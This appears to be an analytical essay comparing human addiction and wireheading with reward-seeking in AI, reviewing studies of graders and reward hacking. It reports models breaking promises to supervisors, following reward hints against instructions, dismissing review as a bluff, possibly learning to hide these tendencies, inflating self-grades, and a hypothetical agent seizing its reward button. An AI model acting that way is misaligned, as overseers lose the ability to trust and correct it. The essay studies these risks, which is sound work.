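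*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the case most like addiction, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to an extract in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day despite episodes of disturbed heart rhythm, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to make the current stronger.

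The woman's tampering with her brain stimulator is about as close to literal wireheading as a person has come. Yet she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back each time after a short break. A reward optimizer would have no obvious reason to ask for limits. She probably cared about other things and could act on them for a while. She might have hoped a pause would make the stimulation more enjoyable later, but this seems less likely because by then it was associated with anxiety attacks, compulsive water drinking and almost complete inactivity.

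Portenoy et al. conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. If so, addiction doesn't require a drug, or any external object other than a dial. But it doesn't follow that their patient wanted reward. She may have wanted the erotic sensations or pain relief, and nobody showed that the current acted as a learning signal in her brain.

### Wireheading without wanting reward

An agent can also wirehead without having reward as its goal. Suppose a training process scores programs by reading a number from a computer's memory. A program that changes the number directly will get a high score, so training will favour such a program if one ever turns up. The program might be pursuing a large number in that location, or just repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. It could keep changing the number even after someone disconnected the number from training and changing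 it no longer brought any reward.

Something similar could happen to people. Most people know that electrodes in the right part of the brain might feel wonderful, but the thought does little to motivate them because the brain's reward circuits learn only from experience. If a surgeon implants the electrodes anyway, those circuits begin to strengthen whatever the person does to keep the current on. The person may then fight to keep the device without ever having wanted reward in general.

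None of these three patients received an electrode because of a lifelong search for reward, and each became attached to a particular button only after using it. This before-and-after contrast is more useful than the lack of recreational brain surgery, which defenders of shard theory sometimes cite as evidence that people don't pursue reward. The lack of such surgery is weak evidence because brain surgery is dangerous and few surgeons would agree to it.

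Drug use can have the effects of wireheading because the drug acts on the brain's learning signals, even though the person is trying to get whisky.

### Four descriptions of an addicted person

Claim 4 has at least three alternatives. An addicted person could have a strong drug shard, have distorted "wanting", or be choosing as people ordinarily do. These explanations lead to different predictions and have different weaknesses.

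| Description | Would they take the signal without the drug? | Would they want to lose the desire? | Hardest thing to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward optimizer | Yes, from any source | Only if losing it brought more reward | Asking others to take the source away |
| Learner with a strong drug shard | Only if it resembled the drug or they learned to want it | Yes, if their other shards opposed it | Why the shard grew so strong in this person |
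| Learner with distorted "wanting" | Not unless the source itself became attractive | Yes, if they judged the drug not worth it | Drug use that continues without any craving |
| Ordinary chooser | Yes, if it beat the alternatives | It depends on their other preferences | Using while still resolved not to |

The shard description and the distorted "wanting" description are the hardest to tell apart, since both involve a pull that depends on the situation and may not match the person's judgment. But a shard's strength comes from past reinforcement, while "wanting" can change at once with the state of the body, as it did in the rats that approached a salt lever they had always avoided. Those rats had never been short of salt before, so reinforcement couldn't have built a salt-seeking shard for that state, even if the body's state is part of the context that activates a shard.

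The great advantage of the ordinary-chooser description is that it needs no special mechanism. According to Holton and Berridge, its supporters explain drug use by the same structure of beliefs and desires as any other intentional act. The description fits the cocaine users who took five dollars instead of a dose. It is less convincing for people who say they break a resolution while still holding it, although Ainslie's account of discounting can explain resolutions that fail moments after they are made.

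Different descriptions may also fit different people. McNally, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences*, distinguish three reasons why people keep using drugs despite harm. Some don't recognise the consequences, some recognise them but value the drug too highly, and some act out of habit. The first group could be choosing in the ordinary way but from false beliefs. The second could have distorted "wanting" or a strong shard. None of the three groups has to be pursuing reward as such.

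Claim 4 is therefore probably false of most addicted people, at least if it means that they are reward optimizers. They are reinforcement learners, as everyone is. Someone who takes drugs purely for the feeling, and would happily get the same feeling from a machine, may come close to being a reward optimizer. But if that feeling is also what they care about most, they are not acting against their values, so the rest of claim 4 is false of them.

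### One value outbidding the others

Shard theory suggests that in addiction, one of the person's values outweighs the others, rather than reward overriding the person's values. By the definition in CHAI's summary, a drug habit is as much a value as friendship is. Reward had its effect earlier, when it made the drug-seeking value strong.

One drawback of this approach is that it makes "value" very broad. A reluctance to take a COVID test, learned from a miserable week of isolation, would count as a value. Most people would call that an aversion and find it odd to say that the person values not being tested.

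A more serious worry is that the description only relabels the conflict. If a man stays sober on Monday and drinks on Tuesday, a proponent can say that his drinking shard was stronger than his sober shards only on Tuesday. Unless researchers can measure a shard's strength before the man acts, no behaviour could count against this explanation. Critics have asked what a shard is made of, whether it changes size and how researchers could find one in a neural network. Without answers, the theory is hard to test in people.

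The shard account does make some predictions. If a drug shard is bound to the contexts that built it, people should use less after moving somewhere very different, as soldiers did when they came home from Vietnam. But theories based on cues or on alternatives to the drug predict this too. If foresight protects people, those who try a drug before they understand it should be at greater risk of addiction. Researchers could test this, but they would have to separate the effect of understanding from other differences between people who start early and those who start later.

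Shard theory also offers an explanation of why many people try a drug without becoming addicted. peligrietzer, writing on an AI forum, describes taking ketamine before sitting down to study mathematics. The experience was rewarding, which should have strengthened the decision to do it again. But the writer also learned more about the drug's effects, which conflicted with an older and stronger value, and was on balance disinclined to repeat the experience.

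This fills part of the gap in Udell's account, because a person can learn from the first dose as well as foresee it. It works only if reinforcement is gradual enough for the other values to respond in time. One anecdote about ketamine can't show how often reinforcement is that gradual, and a drug that reinforces very strongly may leave less time.

The theory can also explain how people talk themselves into a lapse. Other shards would oppose an open plan to drink, so a drinking shard might instead support a plan to see friends who happen to be in a bar. The other shards wouldn't oppose seeing friends, and by the time the drink is on the table, the context favours drinking. Critics object that all the shards draw on the same knowledge, so if one can predict that the evening will end in drinking, the others should be able to predict it too. A possible reply is that people ask fewer questions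 about plans they like.

Some versions of the theory restore a difference between the drug and a person's other values. They add a planner, which looks for actions that satisfy as many shards as possible and can decide that some shards should be removed. An addiction is then like a severe fear of spiders, which affects what a person does even though they don't value having it and may seek therapy to remove it. The distinction is substantive because it predicts who would take a pill that ended the craving. It also resembles Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict.

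But a shard can conflict with a person's other shards without being alien to the person. The churchgoer who vowed every Sunday to stop dancing might also have taken a pill to end the desire to dance. And people like Jake, who didn't know who he was without cocaine, have other values that support using the drug. For them, therapy would have to change much more than one shard.

### Are people already good at wireheading?

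Critics of shard theory object that people constantly hack their reward systems by eating junk food, scrolling through social media, watching fiction and playing video games for hours, none of which does much for survival or reproduction. If they are right, a theory that explains why people don't wirehead is explaining something false. The critics add that an account of human values should explain why one person becomes addicted to fentanyl while another raises six children.

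Defenders reply that by wireheading they mean only pursuing the most intense reward available by acting directly on the brain, and that even if drug use counts, people do it far less than reward maximizers would. They suggest that most people form their first values in childhood, when they have few chances to wirehead, and that by the time people understand they could, almost any situation activates some value that opposes wireheading.

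The two sides are partly talking about different things. A video game may use the brain's reward system for something it didn't evolve to do, but the player usually wants to win the game, and might be bored by a button that produced the same brain activity. So the popularity of games doesn't show that people pursue reward. Junk food is a better example for the critics, since people often eat it for the taste alone. It suggests that the weak drive to feel good influences ordinary life more than shard theorists tend to admit.

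The critics' demand that the theory explain who becomes addicted is harder to meet. The defenders accept that it is incomplete without an account of genes, which could affect how strongly a person's brain responds to reward or how quickly it learns. Their story about childhood does imply that people with few strong values competing with the drug should be more vulnerable, which fits the finding that married people and people with more education and income were more likely to quit. But marriage and income also make quitting more rewarding and easier to manage, so the finding doesn't favour shard theory over the choice accounts.

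Marriage and income also can't explain why only some of the genetically identical mice persisted under punishment. An adequate theory would have to explain why the strength of the pull varies, which neither side of this exchange has done.

### Addiction as a measure that stops working

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) instead locate the failure in how the brain measures value. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they treat addiction as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main illustration is from Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government paid people for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps released to breed, and some residents began farming rats.

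John and colleagues call this proxy failure and divide it into four parts. A regulator has a goal, can't observe it fully, and rewards agents according to a proxy, which is something easier to measure. In Hanoi the regulator was the government, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was tails and the agents were the residents. Applied to addiction, the parts are:

- **Goal:** the person's fitness or wellbeing.
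- **Proxy:** dopamine signals, and the strengths of connections between neurons that those signals change.
- **Regulator:** the circuits that decide which behaviour gets priority.
- **Agents:** the brain's representations of possible actions and things, which compete for attention, time and energy.

A drug raises the proxy directly, whether or not it serves the goal. The brain then strengthens the connections behind drug use, and drug use displaces other activities. The representations have no intentions, so proxy failure can happen without anyone deliberately exploiting the proxy.

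This usefully corrects claim 4. The people of Hanoi knew about the bounty on rat tails and wanted it. If the analogy holds, the addicted person is more like the government, which paid for more and more tails without getting rid of the rats, than like a resident farming rats. The person doesn't have to be pursuing the proxy, because the mechanism that relies on it works without their intending it.

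Some of the evidence for this account is disputed. John and colleagues say that drugs reduce the brain's sensitivity to dopamine, which leads people to take more, whereas Robinson and Berridge think the important change is sensitization. A corrupted proxy also doesn't guarantee addiction. John and colleagues note that most people hold back from drugs through self-control, and that law and social life can help or hinder them.

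The hardest part is specifying the goal. The account is supposed to work whether the goal is biological fitness, utility or wellbeing, but these can conflict. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives the example of birth control, which improves people's lives but reduces the number of children they have. Evolution may be correcting the brain's weakness for drugs, for instance by spreading a gene in some populations that makes alcohol less attractive, but that takes generations. Ainslie argues that within a lifetime, people's goals must depend on patterns of reward.

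If that is right, addicted people pursue reward in the same sense as everyone else, and the drug can't be drawing them away from goals that have nothing to do with reward. Ainslie instead distinguishes addiction by how long the preference lasts. On his account, a drug hijacks choice if people prefer it only temporarily, because it is close or because it arouses an appetite they failed to anticipate. A goal is something that outlasts these temporary preferences. Turner could accept most of this and still deny that reward is what people want, since a pattern of reward can explain why someone loves their children even if reward isn't what they love.

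Ainslie's criterion fits Flanagan, whose resolve returned each morning before he broke it again. More strangely, it implies that if Jake's preference for cocaine over everything else was stable, the drug was one of his goals and had not hijacked him. John and colleagues could still call his case a proxy failure because cocaine was ruining his life, but they would need a standard of wellbeing that doesn't depend on what Jake wants.

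## Experiments on whether trained AI models pursue reward

Claim 5 is that an AI trained by reward is liable to end up pursuing reward. In one respect, AI models are easier to study than people. Researchers can change a model's beliefs about what is rewarded, watch whether its behavior changes, and repeat the experiment on copies saved at different stages of training. A comparable experiment on a heroin user would mean changing their beliefs about what their brain rewards and watching whether they switch drugs, which nobody can do.

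### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and wireheading

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend. For example, a model rewarded when its programs pass a set of tests might learn to add a line that makes the computer skip the hard tests. This is reward hacking even if the model adds the line out of habit and would add it when its programs weren't being scored.

A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader, meaning whatever scores its output, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that such a model can behave exactly as its designers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. Its behaviour differs from what they want only when the grader rewards something else and the model's beliefs reflect this.

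Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading, in which an agent acts on the reward signal itself, as a special case of reward hacking. Better tests can fix an ordinary hack, but designers have to keep the reward signal out of the agent's control to prevent wireheading.

There is plenty of evidence that current models hack their rewards and pay attention to how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Some models also discuss their graders in the reasoning they write before answering. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of OpenAI's o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so reading a model's reasoning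 misses some of this behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a model pursues reward is to tell it that its grader prefers one thing and its user another, and see which preference it follows. However, capable models often recognise this as a test. In one case, a model concluded in its written reasoning that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking would have looked like loyalty to the user.

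Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the belief was true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy that behaviour from them.

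A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may adopt that style to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. To separate these explanations, the researchers made the grader's preference conflict with that of users, that of OpenAI's leadership or, as a comparison that should matter little, an invented European Union law.

They then trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped. The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

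grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

In both cases, the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's. The feature f is a style choice with no right answer, such as using double rather than single quotation marks in code.

Suppose the first copy believes that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and it uses double quotes in 80% of its programs. The second copy believes the reverse and uses double quotes in 30%. The grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. If the model sided with users, the gap would be negative. If it ignored both the grader and users, the gap would be zero, because its own habits would affect both copies equally.

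The researchers convert the rates to log-odds before averaging over several features, because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% is 9 points, but it raises the odds elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1. In the example, the gap in log-odds between 80% and 30% is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

### Does the measure work?

The researchers first tested the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly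 favored the grader.

The researchers attribute this error to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. A change in a model's grader gap is probably more reliable than the size of the gap at any one time.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for one style feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These results matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become much more of a reward-seeker.

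The result also links reward hacking to reward-seeking. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and the style feature had nothing to do with passing tests. Learning to cheat apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

### The grader gap over a training run

OpenAI trained o3, which it released in 2025, by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and saved copies called checkpoints along the way. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from a part of this training meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 models, one for each combination of six pairings of the four parties, three style features and two directions of preference. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

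The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party's preferences conflicted with the grader's. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

Better memory for the documents could still produce this pattern. If the early checkpoint already tended to favour the grader and had no preference between the other parties, better memory would mainly increase the grader gap. The researchers examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. Of the four sets of tasks they analysed most closely, the rise was clear on two but smaller and sometimes uncertain on the others.

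### Breaking a promise

Few people care which quotation marks a program uses, so the researchers ran the same experiment on honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

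| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents as it did after coming to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, so that belief didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, even though that copy also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Reward-seeking made the model keep its promises in that case, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

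A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The early checkpoint's raw rates are harder to interpret because both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model. The documents probably caused this drop by drawing attention to honesty in general.

### What the grader gap leaves open

The grader gap shows that a model follows the grader but not why. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval for another purpose, such as avoiding further training that would change its goals. Similarly, an employee who does whatever earns a good appraisal may love praise or may want a promotion. The definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover both motives.

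These experiments also don't apply Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because the model never had to choose between reward and a finished task. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise brought both a finished task and the expected reward. In the style experiments, the program worked with either kind of quotation mark.

The evidence that reward-seeking increased during training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the method had failed. Training on the documents could also change a model in unintended ways. These problems make it hard to say how reward-seeking a given model is, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the late o3 checkpoint was more reward-seeking than the early one.

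Evidence about newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, released in 2026. During training, the model increasingly reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning down. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Some of its success in training therefore seems to have depended on representing the grader.

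### A reward hint against a direct instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 forum post about the same o3 training run, describes an experiment closer to Turner's test. The model receives a simple instruction and a hint that it will earn reward for giving an odd number instead. The number has no other use, so a model that follows the hint gives up the task for the reward.

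The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one did. The same was true when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not a "cost" or "loss", so the late checkpoint was not following every clue in the prompt. It also understood and followed a version of the hint written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read.

Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It also sometimes did so when told that a person would review its reasoning, and in some of these cases it dismissed the threat as a bluff in its written reasoning.

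This is some of the best evidence that a trained model can put reward ahead of its instructions, but the model may instead have taken the hint as a clue to what the developers really wanted. It considered many interpretations of the situation in its reasoning, and in other cases it justified misbehaving by deciding that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. The explicit statement that they didn't want this behavior should have ruled out that interpretation, but only if the model believed it.

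In the discussion of the post, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself for such a trivial reward, so this model probably values reward for its own sake. One of the researchers replies that a model with a hidden goal would risk little, because developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour with retraining that would remove the goal. A model with a long-term goal might also have learned a general habit of pursuing reward because the habit worked well in training.

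The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. The safety training between the two probably explains much of the difference. However, when the released model resisted the hint, it often reasoned at length about whether its alignment was being tested. The researcher therefore thinks that safety training partly removed the tendency and partly taught the model when to hide it. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributed to the improvement.

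### Models that grade themselves

In these experiments, the models could only act on their beliefs about the grader. Africa and Ting gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control of the reward itself. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles. The researchers trained them under three conditions:

- **Control:** the reward was an external score for the answer.
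- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- **Self-grade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting first prove that a reward maximizer in the self-grade condition should always give itself the top grade. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, a top grade earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Giving the top grade every time is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Working honestly for one round and then giving top grades is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so each honest round reduces the model's total discounted reward by at least 0.8.

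The training results were close to this prediction. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while their quality, measured by how closely they matched reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can get unearned reward without abandoning the task.

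Much of the inflation on summaries didn't depend on the incentive. Grades exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 in the self-grade condition, and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating them earned nothing. The honest condition produced little or no inflation for arithmetic and film reviews, where it is clearer whether an answer is right.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to wirehead when designers give it the means, but not that the model came to want reward. The model's answers had no effect on its reward, so training simply made it more likely to write high grades. To test whether this was more than a habit, researchers could stop using the grades as reward, tell the model so, and see whether it kept inflating them, but Africa and Ting did not do this.

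### An agent that can reset its own needs

The self-grading models could earn the maximum reward in every round. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether wireheading is still a problem when it can bring only limited reward. The agent in that paper earns reward by reducing its needs, as in the homeostatic models of addiction.

The agent moves around a small grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs: seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent satisfies it. The agent's discomfort is the sum of the squares of its needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent earns reward equal to any fall in discomfort and loses reward when discomfort rises, so it can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Reaching the goal quickly earns almost 1 more.

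Metoyer then gave the agent an action that set all its needs to zero. The first use earns a reward of 0.75, but a second use one step later earns only about 0.0001 if each need grows by 1/160 per step. The best plan, which can earn about 1.7 in total, is to use the action once or twice and still go to the goal.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and most never found this plan. With the reset action, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

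Metoyer describes this result as a failure to learn the task, although it looks like wireheading that destroys an agent's interest in everything else. The agents reset their needs on only 6% to 27% of steps. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would do so on 14%, and the agents' behaviour as a whole was close to random. They also earned less than half the available reward, so they were hardly maximizing it.

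The reset action removes some useful guidance, because picking up the key earns no reward if the need to grasp objects is already at zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents rewarded only for reaching the goal also lacked that guidance, and in one comparison they solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs and a reset action solved it in only 1 of 20.

A penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 helped in only a few. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep pressing despite the larger penalty. Their response suggests that the reset action had no unusual influence on their behavior. The experiment also shows that it is risky to infer a motive from neglect of a task, because an agent with a wireheading button may fail at everything else and still be bad at getting reward.

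### Do language models get addicted to gambling?

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for signs of addiction. Six language models each started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. A player who knew the odds and wanted the most money on average would not have bet.

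The models went bankrupt in 0–3% of games when every bet had to be $10, and in 5–72%, depending on the model, when they could bet between $5 and $100. Larger bets are not the only reason, because in another test, models that could bet any amount up to a maximum went bankrupt more often on average than models that had to bet that maximum every time.

Being able to change the bet after a loss seems to matter most. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, and in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it. When it could choose again each round, it went bankrupt in 85%. Across the six models, a single loss raised the share of remaining money they staked by 58% when they could choose the amount. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10%, mostly because the same $10 bet is a larger share of $90 than of $100.

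In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their targets during play in almost half of those games. But telling them to maximize reward made no difference to the bankruptcy rate in that game, which is a reason to doubt that they gambled to pursue reward.

Chasing losses and moving one's target are signs of problem gambling. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the models' behaviour, and do not claim that the models have cravings or withdrawal. The similarity to addiction is weaker than the title suggests, because addiction develops over repeated use. The models played separate games, and the experiment didn't test whether gambling in one made them more drawn to the next.

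The models may have learned to gamble this way from text about human gamblers. Adding an example of a player who raised the stakes had little effect in most cases, so the models weren't simply copying from the prompt. They could still have been copying patterns from their training data, which contains far more text.

### "Drugs" for AI models

In *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tried to make drugs for AI models. They created "euphorics", texts or images designed to be as attractive as possible to a particular model. To make an image, they started with random noise and adjusted its pixels to make the model prefer it in a series of forced choices. The images look like static to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling families or rainbows.

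In the test most like drug-taking, a model chose among four unlabelled options. One led to euphoric images, and the others led to pleasant ordinary images, unpleasant ordinary images or images designed to repel the model. The model had to learn by trial and error what each option led to. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the study, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 82% and 78% of the time over 100 rounds, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

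Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, overstates this result by reporting it as a human-like level of addiction. The researchers designed the images so that models would choose them, and the models did. Someone who tries four dishes at a buffet and keeps returning to the best one isn't addicted to it. To find something closer to addiction, researchers would have to show that a model still chose the euphoric option when it carried a serious penalty, or that the model's preference for it kept growing after the model had learned which option was which.

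One experiment did require something like a sacrifice, because it offered models euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. The offer made them more willing to comply, which suggests that the images could compete with their safety training, but the effect was usually under five percentage points. Models even preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life in some choices, but these were hypothetical.

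The images also work differently from a drug such as cocaine, which acts on the brain's learning signals. The images appeal to preferences that a model already has, and seeing them doesn't retrain it, so choosing them isn't wireheading.

It is also unclear whether the models enjoy the images. After seeing them, models rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3. But Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that such studies don't separate pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Much of the evidence in Ren's study comes from showing models transcripts of conversations as if they had taken part in them, and asking which made them happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation went better, or by responding as a cheerful assistant would. Without a separate measure of "liking", researchers can't test whether a model's attraction to these images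 exceeds any pleasure it gets from them.

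## How far the comparison with addiction holds for AI

Some people defend claim 5 by pointing to addiction rather than to experiments on AI. They argue that if reward can overpower values in people who have many of them, it could do the same in an AI. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two cases are, and an AI could differ from an addicted person in ways that make it safer or more dangerous.

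How far the comparison holds depends largely on the kind of AI. A language model first learns to predict human text, during pretraining, and only then receives rewards, while other agents learn nearly everything they do from reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies agents that would learn as the brain does, writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that aligning them is a different and much harder problem than aligning today's language models. His arguments about addiction therefore apply only loosely to a model like o3.

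### Values before drugs

People usually encounter addictive drugs after they have come to care about other things, so foresight can protect them. Turner's advice follows the same order by keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. By then, the tidying robot should care enough about tidying to leave the button alone.

In 2022 Turner doubted that an agent would think about reward early in training. Turner argued that an agent putting rubbish away in a blue room had no more reason to think "this will lead to reward" than "this will lead to blue walls". In 2025 Turner admitted overlooking pretraining. A language model has learned about graders and reward hacking from text before it receives its first reward. If it thinks about the grader while writing an answer that scores well, training may strengthen that thought along with the rest. Turner now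 accepts that this may well happen, but says only evidence can settle the question.

Pretraining can also help. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that sees the letter "a" come next in a text learns to write "a" there. A model trained on human writing therefore tends to behave as people do, including showing kindness, without being rewarded for it. So a language model starts reinforcement learning with some human-like tendencies as well as a concept of reward, and training can strengthen either.

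*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in the language model OLMo-2-32B that separates pleasant passages from unpleasant ones. The pattern was there after pretraining but hardly affected the model's choices. Most of its effect on them developed during a later stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A concept of reward might likewise have little effect on a model's choices until later training, although the experiment did not test that.

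The AI's main disadvantage is that, unlike a person who can refuse a first drink, it can't refuse the reward that follows its actions in training. In this respect, it is more like a patient whose surgeon has already implanted the electrode. Foresight would protect the model's values only if the model avoided the rewarded actions themselves. Turner's advice may stop an agent from pressing the button, but it offers less protection when developers press it many thousands of times and the model can think about why.

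### Is refusing cocaine a failure?

Byrnes treats people who avoid addictive drugs as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's goals differ from what its reward function scores highly. In the agents Byrnes considers, the reward function scores what happens, but the agent plans with a value function, a learned forecast of reward. The reward function would give cocaine a high score, but someone who has never taken it plans with a value function that the drug hasn't yet changed, and that function assigns a low value to taking it.

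Suppose a person expects a reward of −5 from a drug that would actually give 10, and values an evening with friends at 4. They choose the friends, and the forecast stays at −5 because nothing corrects it. If they take the drug anyway, and each dose moves the forecast halfway towards the actual reward, the forecast rises to 2.5 after one dose and 6.25 after two, at which point they prefer the drug.

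Some people with addictions change the reward itself. A drinker may take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. Byrnes describes this as people essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their values. We admire this in a person, but an AI agent that did the same would worry a programmer who had relied on the reward function to determine what the agent wants.

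Defenders of shard theory cite the same refusals as good news. The refusals are reassuring only if we would want an AI to protect its early values.

One critic drew a different lesson, arguing that if people don't want cocaine, reinforcement learning within a lifetime can't fully explain what they want. The critic concluded that evolution must have given us our attachment to real things, and that an agent shaped only by its own rewards would be drawn to wireheading. Such an agent might care about a red button at first, but a slightly smarter one would notice the wire behind the button and follow it to its own reward circuit.

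Byrnes replied that agents that try wireheading do get hooked, but that nobody gets hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. An agent that cares about the button would destroy what it cares about if it cut into the wall and shorted the wire.

This fits how people become addicted, but a description alone can sometimes create a desire. A smoker who hears that e-cigarettes give the same satisfaction may want one before trying it. Likewise, an agent that already valued high scores might want an easier source of them as soon as it learned of one. Byrnes's reply therefore works best for agents that don't yet care about anything close to reward, and a language model that has learned to please graders may already care about something like it.

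### An agent with no other interests

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how someone might addict an AI on purpose. Programmers connect the reward function to a physical button, and someone presses it a few times while the agent watches. The agent should then want more presses, much as a person wants a drug they have tried, and it will work to get them. For example, its owner could give it $100,000, promise to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion, and spend a year checking for fraud before pressing.

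Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough agent would seize the button and might kill anyone who could interfere. The agent wants the button pressed and probably doesn't want reward as such, just as a hungry person wants food. That distinction matters for claim 5 but does little to make the plan safer, since an agent could seize the button for either reason.

In the discussion of *Reward button alignment*, a critic objected that addicted people often want to stop wanting their drug, and that an AI might similarly see its attachment to the reward button as foreign and remove it. Byrnes answered that the wish to stop comes from a person's other drives, which compete with the drug. Under his plan, programmers would remove that competition by making the agent's other drives much weaker than its drive for the button, or by switching them off and erasing its learned values before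 the button is first pressed. Byrnes compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal, except that the button still appeals to the agent.

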